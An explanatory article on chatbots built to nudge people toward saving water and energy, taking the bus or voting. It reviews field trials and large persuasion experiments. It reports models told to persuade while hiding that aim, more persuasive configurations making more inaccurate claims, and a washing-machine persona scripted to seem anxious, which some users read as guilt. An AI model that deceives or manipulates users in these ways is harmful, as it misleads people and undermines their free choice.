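# Chatbots that encourage environmental and civic behaviour: what they achieve and when they are ethical

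## What does it mean for a chatbot to nudge people toward a public good?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Older chatbots follow a script, while newer ones run on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and generates a reply to whatever a user writes. Governments, charities, researchers and companies use both kinds to encourage actions they consider good for everyone, such as saving water, taking the bus, giving to charity and voting.

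*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and testing of a chatbot that students in Beijing dormitories used on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, in the winter of 2024–25. Every day the students typed in figures from their electricity meter and shower bills, and every week the chatbot sent back a report on what they had used. Some students also received advice fitted to their own habits, such as taking a slightly shorter shower, with a rough estimate of the monthly saving. A household with a water meter could use the same design.

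Before an election in 2019, Resistbot, a political chatbot in the United States, sent its users a reminder to vote, with the location and opening hours of polling places. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, measured the effect on turnout.

Both chatbots could influence people only through words, since neither could fine anyone or turn off a tap. Words can influence people in quite different ways.

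### Nudge, boost, persuasion and manipulation

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They define a nudge as any feature of the way a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, a shop's chatbot might preselect slow, low-emission delivery. The customer can change this with one word, but many people will leave it selected, as the shop intends.

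Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, define boosts as interventions that target people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. A travel chatbot boosts when it teaches a user a simple rule for comparing the emissions of a train and a flight. So does a chatbot that teaches voters "lateral reading", which means searching for what others have written about the source of a doubtful web page instead of studying the page more closely. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, take this example from professional fact-checkers.

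Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention. If the shop stops preselecting slow delivery, its customers should go back to choosing fast delivery. A traveller who has learned the rule about emissions still knows it after deleting the chatbot. The test works only for clear cases, because the researchers also recognise short-term boosts, which help only in one setting.

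Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind or behaviour through arguments or appeals. A water utility's chatbot persuades when it tells residents that the reservoir is a third full and that the utility is asking for shorter showers now because they would delay rationing. Residents can see the aim and dispute the reasons.

Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person by how it works, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists familiar tactics such as exaggerating the advantages of one option, nagging, laying on guilt and threatening to sulk. A chatbot would be manipulating a resident if it invented a figure for the neighbours' savings, or if its designers made it sound hurt after every long shower. Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common, and *An Elusive Concept*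 (2025) suggests that perhaps no definition will ever cover them all.

Real conversations mix nudges, boosts and persuasion. The weekly report in Beijing compared each student's consumption with that of participants of the same gender and level of study, which is a standard nudge. The advice named particular appliances and routines, and a student might learn something lasting from it, as with a boost. The estimate of savings, put in everyday terms, gave a reason to act, so it was persuasion, though someone had to choose a comparison that would make a small number feel worth the effort. Li and colleagues call the whole combination a "nudge". Many studies use the word this loosely, so readers can't infer from the label which mechanism produced the effect.

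Whether a message is manipulative can depend on whether it is true. A peer comparison informs people if the number is accurate but deceives them if someone made it up. Even an accurate message might be manipulative because of which facts it includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a chatbot that answers in three sentences always leaves something out.

Users' feelings don't reliably mark the border either. Rüger, Janssen and colleagues compared two ways for a chatbot to steer people toward more sustainable shipping, a default and "social proof" (a message about what other people do). Participants who saw the social proof reported feeling more manipulated, and that feeling helped to explain how the message affected their choice. Yet the default relies on people not bothering to decide. Participants may have resented the social proof because they could see that it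 was meant to influence them.

### Why people leave these acts undone

Most of the benefit of saving water or voting goes to other people, which is why researchers call these actions "pro-social" and why many people don't do them.

Imagine a town of 10,000 households that share one reservoir in a drought. For each household, the inconvenience of cutting back is equivalent to losing \$5 a month. The water it saves is worth \$20 a month to the town, but that benefit is spread evenly over all 10,000 households, so each one, including the household that cut back, gains a fifth of a cent. A household that considers only its own interest therefore won't cut back, whether or not its neighbours do. But if all 10,000 households cut back, each would gain \$20 a month for \$5 of inconvenience and be \$15 a month better off.

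This is the collective action problem. Write *b* for the total benefit of one household's act, *c* for what that household gives up to do it and *n* for the number of households that share the benefit. The problem arises when *b*/*n* < *c* < *b*, which means the act is worthwhile for the group but not for the household. A household that benefits from the fuller reservoir without saving any water is a free rider. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses air pollution as an example, where one person's restraint has too small an effect for anyone to notice, including that person. The current entry distinguishes cases in which people must contribute something from cases in which they must hold back. Voting is an example of the first and saving water of the second.

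Real cases are less clear-cut than the example. A household that saves water usually lowers its own bill a little, and many people vote, recycle and give to charity even though they personally lose more than they gain. Some people who fail to act aren't free riding, such as those who meant to vote but didn't know where to go.

A chatbot can't do much about *n*, but it can lower *c* by finding the least annoying way to use less water or by telling people when polls are open. It can also bring in considerations that the sum leaves out, such as fairness, habit or what the neighbours are doing.

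### From sensors at the sink to language models

Programs that try to change behaviour existed before chatbots could hold a decent conversation. In a 2002 book, the psychologist BJ Fogg named them persuasive technology, which he defined as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors" (quoted in Froehlich, 2012, *Reflections of Ourselves*).

The MIT Media Lab's *WaterBot* was a device of this kind for the bathroom sink. It measured water use with flow sensors and responded with light, bar graphs and sound. Its designers used techniques from psychology, including social validation, scarcity and a variable schedule of reinforcement, in which rewards arrive unpredictably, as they do on a slot machine. WaterBot had the advantage of acting while the tap was running, but it couldn't detect why people were using the water, and they couldn't ask it questions.

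Messaging bots such as Resistbot moved the exchange to the phone, where a scripted bot could reach many people for very little money. But with scripts and fixed rules, designers must decide beforehand which kinds of user exist, what each kind might do, and which advice fits each case. Language models require less of this planning because they can write advice for a situation a user describes in plain words, and revise it the following week.

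There is still little research on this subject. *Synthesizing Design Knowledge for Persuasive Conversational Agents in Sustainability* (Strohmann, Schoormann and colleagues) drew on only 26 publications that dealt directly with it. *Persuasive Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (Giudici, Crovari and Garzotto, 2025) surveyed the agents by design, persuasion strategy, environmental issue and, where they had been evaluated, method of evaluation.

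The Beijing chatbot is an example of a purpose-built chatbot. Before the trial, the team collected conservation tips from 3,219 public documents. Each week, GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, selected relevant tips for each student, and models from OpenAI's o1 family wrote a message based on the student's profile, recent consumption and earlier exchanges. The models' instructions allowed only low-risk suggestions and ruled out any that might compromise safety or hygiene. A researcher checked every piece of personalised advice before it went out.

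Both companies' models are general-purpose, and other people use them for homework and computer code. The team gave them a specific purpose by adding a goal, a library, a stream of data about each student and a human check. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has none of these when it gives green or civic advice in passing. For example, it might put the train first when someone asks for the quickest way to the airport, or mention beans and emissions when someone asks for a chilli recipe. The developer's training and instructions shape these replies, not a goal chosen by a water agency, and nobody measures what the user does afterwards. We can therefore learn little from an experiment on a purpose-built chatbot about how general assistants affect their users' behaviour, even when the underlying model is the same.

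### How to read the experiments

Stanford researchers asked people to wash dishes three times at a "smart" tap. During the second round only, one of the team secretly controlled the temperature and flow, and participants used about 26% less water than in the first. In the third round the tap worked normally again, and they still used 10% less than in the first. Participants may have learned to save water from using the smart tap, but they may also have become quicker at washing dishes with practice. Since everyone used the controlled tap in the same round, the comparison can't separate these effects.

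The remedy is a control group of people who go through the same weeks without the chatbot. The researchers should also assign people to the groups at random. If people choose for themselves, the keen ones will sign up for the chatbot, and the effect of their keenness will be mistaken for the effect of the chatbot.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned 233 students to three groups, all of which got weekly reports on their consumption through the same chatbot. The control group, which received only a text report, cut its electricity use by 14.1% from its earlier level. The reports themselves may explain that drop, or the daily task of entering readings, or the season. Students who also received personalised advice cut their use by 32.4%, so only the difference of 18.3 percentage points can be attributed to the advice. The third group got the report as a picture, without advice, and cut its use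 by 16.0%, so the picture seems to have made little difference. Because every group used the chatbot, the trial can't show how they would have compared with students who had no chatbot.

The difference between 32.4% and 14.1% is 18.3 percentage points. The same result can be described by saying that the advice more than doubled the saving, or that students who received it used about 22% less electricity than the control group. Percentage points are the safest of these measures because a small starting figure doesn't make them look larger. In Mann's experiment, the reminder raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, or 18 more voters for every 1,000 people reminded.

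Chance could also explain some of these differences. For hot water, the advice group was 9.8 points ahead of the control group, but if the advice had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance in about nine trials out of a hundred. For electricity, the figure is between one and two in a hundred. Chance is a bigger problem in small studies. Giudici, Abbo and colleagues (2024), in *Delivering Green Persuasion Strategies with a Conversational Agent*, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an agent that used several strategies and one that used a single strategy. With only 29 participants, only a very large difference would have been significant.

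A study can measure four kinds of outcome, each harder to change than the last. The first is attitude, such as whether someone thinks that saving water matters. The second is stated intention, what people say they will do, and the third is self-reported behaviour, what they say they have done. The fourth is observed behaviour, which a meter, a payment or an official record captures. Gains in the easier outcomes often don't carry over to the harder ones. Li and colleagues cite a vaccination trial in which chatbot conversations raised parents' intentions, but 45 days later the gain had gone and the parents reported no extra vaccinations.

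Largely the same Beijing team has studied two of these rungs. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,515 university participants, some of whom saw sample messages. On a five-point scale, intention to conserve averaged 3.63 among those who saw no message, 3.79 among those who saw usage statistics and 3.93 among those who saw statistics plus advice from a language model. The highest average is 8.3% above the lowest. The abstract gives a figure of 18.0%, but that is the largest change the researchers estimated for any single participant. Participants also ranked the model's advice as the least important part of the message, yet in the later trial, with real meters, this kind of advice made the difference between the groups. The two studies involved different students and conditions, but the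 contrast is a reason to be wary of asking people what influences them.

Even the later trial doesn't provide quite the strongest kind of evidence, because students copied out the readings themselves. The team's weekly check of the electricity figures flagged fewer than 1% of the entries it could compare, and in a pilot study the typed numbers matched screenshots. Three months after the intervention, the researchers had only the students' own reports that the savings had lasted, which are weaker evidence than the readings.

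American voter rolls record whether a registered person voted, so studies of turnout can check what people did. Studies of which candidate a chatbot led people to support have to rely on what those people report, because the ballot is secret.

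## How can a conversation change what a person does?

Suppose a city's transport agency wants fewer people to drive to work, so it builds a chatbot that encourages commuters to take the bus. It would probably start with a general-purpose language model, which can already hold a conversation about buses. But the model has no information about what the agency wants, when the buses run, who is writing or what that person wrote last week. The agency has to supply all of this as text, because a language model generates each reply by continuing the text it is given.

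### How to build a persuasive chatbot

The agency begins by writing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the program places before every conversation and users normally don't see. These set the chatbot's goal, tone and limits. For example, the agency might tell the chatbot to suggest taking the bus one or two days a week, keep its messages short and never suggest walking along the ring road. The instructions also determine how open the chatbot is about its purpose. In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade people to sign petitions without revealing this aim. The agency could just as easily tell its chatbot to begin by stating who runs it and why.

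A model that relies only on its training may quote an outdated fare or list a bus route that doesn't exist. The agency therefore puts its timetables, fares and route maps in a library. When a user asks a question, the program searches the library, gives the model the most relevant passages and instructs it to answer from them. A chatbot that works this way is called grounded. If there are only a few facts, the operator can skip the search and paste them all into every conversation, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) did in *Whale You Go Green?* with the carbon footprints of different kinds of packaging. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) compared a chatbot that had a list of climate actions sorted by impact with the same model without the list.

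A chatbot's advice can be only partly based on published sources. In the Beijing dormitories, Li and colleagues' program combined tips from its library with others that the model generated, then chose among them. A student could therefore receive a tip that had no published source.

The chatbot needs data about a person to tailor its advice to them. Commuters can type in their address and working hours or let the program fetch records from a travel card or parking account. The Beijing program had consumption figures and each student's answers to a psychological questionnaire.

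The agency also has to build the memory, because a model retains nothing between conversations unless the program saves the information and includes it in the next one. Whole transcripts soon become unwieldy, so a program may keep a summary instead. The Beijing program rewrote its summary of each student every week and stored it with its earlier suggestions and any comments the student made on them.

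The last decision is when to send messages. A separate scheduler starts the conversation, either at a fixed hour or after an event such as a new meter reading. Advice about taking the bus is little use to someone already sitting in traffic, but it might help the evening before. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, "receive" and "accept". Good timing helps mostly with the first, since people have to open a message before they can accept it.

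### The psychological levers

Feedback shows people their own behaviour, which they often misjudge. Few drivers, for example, could say what they spent on parking last month. Seeing the figure may reveal a gap between what they do and what they would like to do, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't show them how to close it. Specific tips do, by suggesting an action that suits the person's situation, which saves them the effort of working one out.

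Comparison with others gives people a standard for their own behaviour. A commuter who learns that many colleagues take the bus learns that it is feasible, and may not want to be the odd one out. Comparison can also have the opposite effect, because someone who learns that they drive less than average may start to drive more.

Reminders help people who have already decided to act but might forget. They offer no new reason to act, so they can do little for a commuter who dislikes buses. Planning is also meant for people who already intend to act. Psychologists call a plan such as "if it's 7.30 on Tuesday, I'll walk to the stop" an implementation intention. People decide in advance when, where and how they will act, which ties the act to a cue so that they don't have to decide again when the time comes.

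Appeals to identity rely on people's wish to be consistent. The chatbot tells someone they are the sort of person who takes the bus, or reminds them of a green act they have already done, so that driving feels out of character. Appeals to guilt make the person feel bad in a way they can relieve by acting. In a milder version, the chatbot asks them to imagine how much they would regret not acting.

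Designers can give a chatbot a likeable character with a name, a face or a voice. People tend to respond to such a character a little as they would to another person, and may pay more attention to it or trust it more.

In this invented conversation, Marta has let the agency see her parking and travel-card records. On Sunday evening the chatbot, a cartoon heron called Otis (likeable character), tells her that she drove to work four times last week and paid $48 for parking (feedback). Marta answers that the bus takes too long. The chatbot looks up the timetable and replies that the 7.40 express from Mill Road would get her to the office at 8.15, six minutes later than she arrives by car (specific tip). It adds that a third of the people in her building come by bus at least once a week (comparison with others).

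Marta writes that she might try the bus. The chatbot asks which day would be easiest and where she will put her pass the night before (making a plan), and she picks Tuesday and her coat pocket. It then mentions that she told it in the spring about joining a campaign for cleaner air around her daughter's school, and says that taking the bus would be just like her (identity). At 7.15 on Tuesday it sends one line saying that the express leaves in 25 minutes and her pass is in her coat (reminder). The agency decided against having the chatbot add that children would breathe her exhaust if she drove (guilt).

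If Marta catches the bus, nobody can tell which part of the conversation influenced her, or whether any of it did. To find out, researchers have to vary the parts separately and compare the results.

### What changes people's opinions

The largest experiment of this kind is about political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The three studies had 76,977 participants, but this counts some people more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of individuals at 42,357.

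Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They randomly varied which model people talked to, how it had been trained, whether it had information about them, and which of eight persuasion strategies it used.

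Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 9 points, while reading a 200-word message written by the same model moved them by 6. A month later, the effect was 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message, so the extra benefit of a conversation seems to have worn off.

One strategy was simply to tell the model to be as persuasive as it could, which produced an effect of 8.3 points. The table shows how much larger or smaller the effect was with each of the other seven.

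| What the researchers told the model to do | Difference from the plain instruction, in points |
|---|---|
| Give plenty of facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.4 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.8 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.5 |

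Only one of these strategies, showing that other people favour a policy, resembles one from Marta's conversation, and it made no difference. Marta's case is slightly different, though, because when she hears that colleagues take the bus, she learns that the bus is practical, not just that other people approve of it.

Hackenburg and colleagues think facts persuaded best because the chatbots gave so many of them. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all the versions they tested. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third study, models that cited other people's agreement made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as models given the plain instruction, but persuaded slightly less.

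Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested more directly whether the number of claims makes a model persuasive. Without limits, the model replied within a second, in almost 300 words, and was more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. The researchers then limited it to about 50 words and made it wait a minute and a half before each reply. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the model was no more persuasive than the debaters. Because the messages were also shorter and slower, the number of claims may not be solely responsible. But participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned, and about half as much for feeling understood.

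A model's size mattered less than its post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how it behaves. In the 2025 study, ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with an increase of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size but had different post-training, and their results differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. One small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024, so an operator doesn't need the biggest model to get a persuasive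 chatbot. Training models to imitate successful conversations produced no clear gain.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, while others also received details such as age, education and party.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from personalisation, in two smaller experiments in the United States. GPT-4 challenged people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. A third group argued with the model for six turns, and a fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people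 find their own reasons for changing their minds. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest method. It was also the only one in which the model offered no new information or arguments, which fits the finding about claims.

The two teams' results on conversation conflict. Argyle and colleagues could have detected differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have noticed a 3-point advantage like the one in Britain. The results might differ because their participants talked only briefly, discussed two highly divisive issues, or used an older model. The results on personalisation do not conflict, because Argyle and colleagues' experiments were too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points.

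### The cost in accuracy

If claims persuade, their accuracy matters. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share dropped when models were pushed to be more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to give plenty of facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

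The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. However, 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims don't seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones didn't persuade people any better. Perhaps a model that has to produce twenty facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. If so, an honest operator has little to gain from tolerating errors, and could restrict the chatbot to claims from its approved documents. The chatbot would then have fewer claims to make and might be less persuasive.

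Operators can't count on users to catch false claims. In the experiments with debaters, listeners were hardly more likely to think a speaker had lied or made things up when a larger share of the speaker's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

### From opinions to habits

Marta needs to take the bus, and take it again the following week, but she doesn't need to change her opinion of buses. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, and measured both their support for the petitions and whether they signed. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the chatbot versions that increased support the most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. There was no significant correlation between the two effects, though with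 only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate one.

In the second study, instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Making a plan increased signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies increased it by 23.7. Every strategy worked, including appeals to identity and to regret, and the differences between them were modest. The test may have underestimated the effect of planning, because people could sign as soon as the conversation ended, and a plan is supposed to help when hours or days separate the intention from the act.

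Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Few people oppose saving water, so encouraging it is probably more like getting supporters to sign. Tips, plans and reminders might therefore help more than another argument. This is a guess, though, because signing a petition takes a minute and a habit has to be repeated day after day.

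The findings on personalisation may not carry over either. The models in the political experiments personalised their arguments, but the same facts about immigration can persuade many kinds of people. Marta needs personalised advice, because a tip about the Mill Road express is useless to someone who lives across town. This may be why tailored tips affected electricity use in Beijing when tailored arguments had so little effect on opinions. But *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* cites an earlier study in which a personalised chatbot left people less willing to act sustainably than a fixed message did.

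Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tested whether talking to a likeable character changes shopping choices. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk aloud with an animated beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman, to type to a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. Those who spoke to any of the four characters then chose more sustainable products than the other two groups, and the characters didn't differ significantly from one another. The text chatbot seems to have made no difference, because the characters outperformed it by almost the same margin as they outperformed no conversation. Having a face and a voice may therefore matter more than which character has them, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the face from that of the voice. Participants picked products on a screen but didn't buy them.

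Two months later, 287 participants came back. Those who had talked with the whale still chose more sustainable products than those who had talked with no character, although the whale hadn't clearly worked better than the other characters. The researchers had offered participants another session with the same character in the meantime, so the result doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasts two months.

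Other evidence suggests the effects of a single conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the debater experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a related experiment on donations to charity, they could no longer detect an effect after about four and a half months. To keep Marta on the bus, the agency would probably have to keep writing to her, and she would have to keep reading. The political experiments don't show how long she would do so, because the researchers paid people to take part.

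## Do chatbots help people save water and energy at home?

Most studies of chatbots in the home have relied on questionnaires, even though meters can show whether people saved water and energy as they said they would. The trial in the Beijing dormitories appears to be the only one so far to use meter readings to test a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot's advice helped students save electricity, but its effect on hot water use is unclear.

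### What students said they would do

An earlier survey by the same team produced more striking figures. For *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) surveyed students at Tsinghua University in June 2024 and received 1,515 responses, 1,416 of them valid. The survey software randomly assigned students to see no sample message, a weekly report with usage statistics, or the same report plus tips from a language model, each with an estimate of how much it would save.

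The students then rated how strongly they intended to keep an eye on their consumption and to change their habits. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.63 with no message, 3.79 with statistics and 3.93 with statistics and tips. The abstract describes the advantage of the language model's version over ordinary statistics as 88.6%, which comes from this calculation:

- The statistics raised the average by 0.16 points, which is 4.4% of 3.63.
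- The tips raised it by another 0.14 points, which is 3.9% of 3.63.
- Dividing 3.9 by 4.4 gives 0.886, or 88.6%.

The tips added a small gain, nearly as large as the one from the statistics. Both were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The abstract's other headline figure, the 18.0% gain for a single student, is an estimate. Each student saw only one version of the message, so the researchers had to estimate how the same student would have answered after seeing another. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares similar people across groups. The 18.0% is the largest estimated gain, equal to 0.65 points. The average was 0.27 points, or 7.7%, which is close to the 8.3% difference between the group averages. The abstract gives the 18.0% in the same sentence as the 88.6%, although the 88.6% compares averages. For statistics alone, the largest estimated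 gain was 13.7%, so the largest gain with tips was less than a third higher.

The percentage change in a rating also depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had scored the same answers from 0 to 4, the average would have risen from 2.63 to 2.93, a gain of 11.4% instead of 8.3%. Yet Li and colleagues multiplied the dormitories' yearly consumption by 8.3% and estimated that the university could save 3.36 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. For all Chinese universities, they estimated 1.14 billion kWh. They add that students would have to carry out their intentions fully, but even then there is no reason to expect an 8.3% higher rating to mean 8.3% lower consumption.

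The survey has other limits. Students didn't talk to a chatbot. They saw a demonstration in a questionnaire, and it didn't use their own data. The survey also didn't measure their water or electricity use afterwards. The groups answered slightly different questions. Students who saw no message had the university's existing conservation policies in mind, while the others imagined receiving weekly information from a language model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect interest in a new service.

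The most important gap is that no group received ordinary tips. A university can put "turn the heater off when you go out" on a poster without a language model. The 0.14-point gain might have come from getting tips of any kind, or from being told that a model had tailored them, so the survey doesn't show what the model contributed.

Students ranked the tips last, while 65.6% gave first place to the amount they had used. Li and colleagues suggest that the tips may have worked without students noticing. The tips may also have done very little, since the gain was so small. However, the detailed scores give some evidence that the tips helped. The statistics mostly strengthened the intention to watch consumption, from 3.45 to 3.86, while the tips mostly strengthened the intention to change habits, from 3.68 to 3.80. This fits their purposes, since statistics show people how much they use and tips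 suggest what to change.

### Talking to a washing machine

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have let people talk to actual chatbots in very small studies. In the experiment on mixing persuasion strategies, Giudici and colleagues asked 29 people to imagine that their home was using too much electricity. Their chatbot, Ecobot, followed programmed rules and used invented consumption data. It began by telling participants that their air conditioner had used 50 kWh and that this seemed too much.

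One version of Ecobot gave only feedback on consumption, while the other also compared the home with other households and set goals. People talked to the fuller version for about 17 minutes, compared with 12 for the simpler one, and felt more of a personal connection with it. But their intentions to act sustainably were almost identical, at 4.49 and 4.51 out of 7, so conversation length would have been a misleading measure of which version was more persuasive.

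A later study, *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (Giudici, Scherini and colleagues, 2025), tested a chatbot meant to help people do their laundry when solar panels were producing the most electricity. The chatbot, called Washy, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It looked up a solar power forecast, suggested a time and could start a real washing machine through a smart plug. Twenty-six people tried it in a laboratory fitted out as a smart home.

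For 14 of the participants, the chatbot spoke as the washing machine. The researchers had instructed it to be caring but slightly anxious, to get stressed when people ignored its advice and to show relief when they followed it. The other 12 participants used a plain assistant with the same functions. Participants' confidence in their ability to save energy rose from 4.21 to 4.96 out of 7, with no significant difference between the two versions. Those who talked to the washing machine reported more rapport with their chatbot than those who used the plain assistant (5.44 compared with 4.65).

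Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the rise in confidence might have come from the chatbot, from trying out a smart home, or from participants wanting to give the researchers the answer they hoped for. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility. The study took place in a laboratory belonging to the energy company Edison, and two of the researchers work for Edison or EDF, another energy company.

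The participants' comments are more informative than their scores. Some found the anxious machine funny or cute, while others thought it was trying to make them feel guilty. One person checked the laundry bookings on the web page instead of asking the chatbot, because it already seemed stressed and they didn't want to upset it further. Another avoided sending unnecessary messages because language models use energy.

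Unlike the other chatbots, Washy could also carry out part of the task. A person who agrees to run the wash at noon only has to confirm a notification, rather than remember to start the machine. This kind of help may matter more than the chatbot's personality, but the study didn't test it, because both versions could start the machine. It also wouldn't necessarily reduce consumption, since a wash at noon uses as much electricity as a wash at night. The benefit comes from using solar power that might otherwise go to waste.

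General assistants can also give energy advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), participants asked ChatGPT about energy data from a sample home and looked for savings that wouldn't disrupt their comfort or routines. They were playing a role, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone used less energy in their own home.

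### What the meters recorded

The dormitory trial comes much closer to answering the question. The current version of *Enhancing behavioral nudges with large language model-based iterative personalization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during the five weeks of messages, rooms that received personalised advice used 0.56 kWh less electricity a day than rooms that received only text reports. The text-report rooms used 2.58 kWh a day, so the saving was about 22%, enough to keep a 100-watt bulb lit for about five and a half hours.

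In the first week, the advice group saved 8.4 percentage points more than the text-report group. The gap grew to 18.3 points by the second week and then stayed about the same. Perhaps students found a few easy changes early on and kept them up. The chatbot kept updating its advice every week, and students rated the later advice as slightly more accurate, but this doesn't seem to have increased the savings.

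Students in the advice group used 31.1 litres of hot water a day and those in the text-report group used 34.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was largest in the first week and then shrank. Li and colleagues think this is because turning off an unused light is little trouble for a student, whereas a shorter shower in winter is unpleasant every time.

The advice probably did reduce electricity use, but it would be unwise to expect a 22% saving in the next trial. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the researchers' figures, is roughly 0.1 to 1.0 kWh a day, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 39%. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been statistically significant.

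The students weren't typical householders either. They volunteered, were paid and typed in their readings almost every day for nine weeks, including four weeks before the messages began. The researchers could use electricity data from only 169 of the 233 participants, mainly because the others missed too many days or had erratic readings. They excluded similar shares of each group, so the comparison is probably fair, but it is weak evidence about people who wouldn't enter readings so often. The students who seemed to benefit most from the advice already cared more about conservation and had more money to live on.

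Like the survey, the trial had no group that received ordinary tips, though the team could have sent one group a random tip from its library every week. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the students needed personalised advice or would have saved as much with any sensible suggestion. Li and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of updating the advice from the effect of sending a richer or more novel message.

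An earlier British project shows how hard it is to run such a trial in ordinary homes. It added a feature to an energy supplier's app that was meant to use artificial intelligence to choose tips based on smart-meter data. The feature wasn't a chatbot, but it had much the same purpose. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Energy Savings Competition (SENS)* (2023) reports that only 250 people joined, so the evaluators had to give up their planned control group. There were also too few users to personalise the tips as intended, so the tips were mostly generic. The supplier went out of business two months before the trial was due to end.

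The users' energy consumption fell, but the evaluators found no sign that the tips had caused this. Energy bills were rising at the time, which gave people another reason to cut back. Users said the tips offered little that was new and weren't personal enough, and many already had some idea of how to save energy. The evaluators warn that the trial can't show whether the feature works, but the complaints suggest that a chatbot has to tell people something they don't already know.

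### What ordinary feedback achieves

Utilities were sending people feedback on their consumption long before they had chatbots, and researchers have measured the effects of this feedback on far more meters than the effects of chatbots. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that such nudges reduce water and energy use by 1% to 15% in homes, hotels and universities. Savings from large programmes tend to be near the bottom of that range. Before its competition, the British government expected smart meters to reduce electricity use by 3% on average. It expected gas use to fall by 2.2% among customers who pay by bill and 0.5% among those who prepay.

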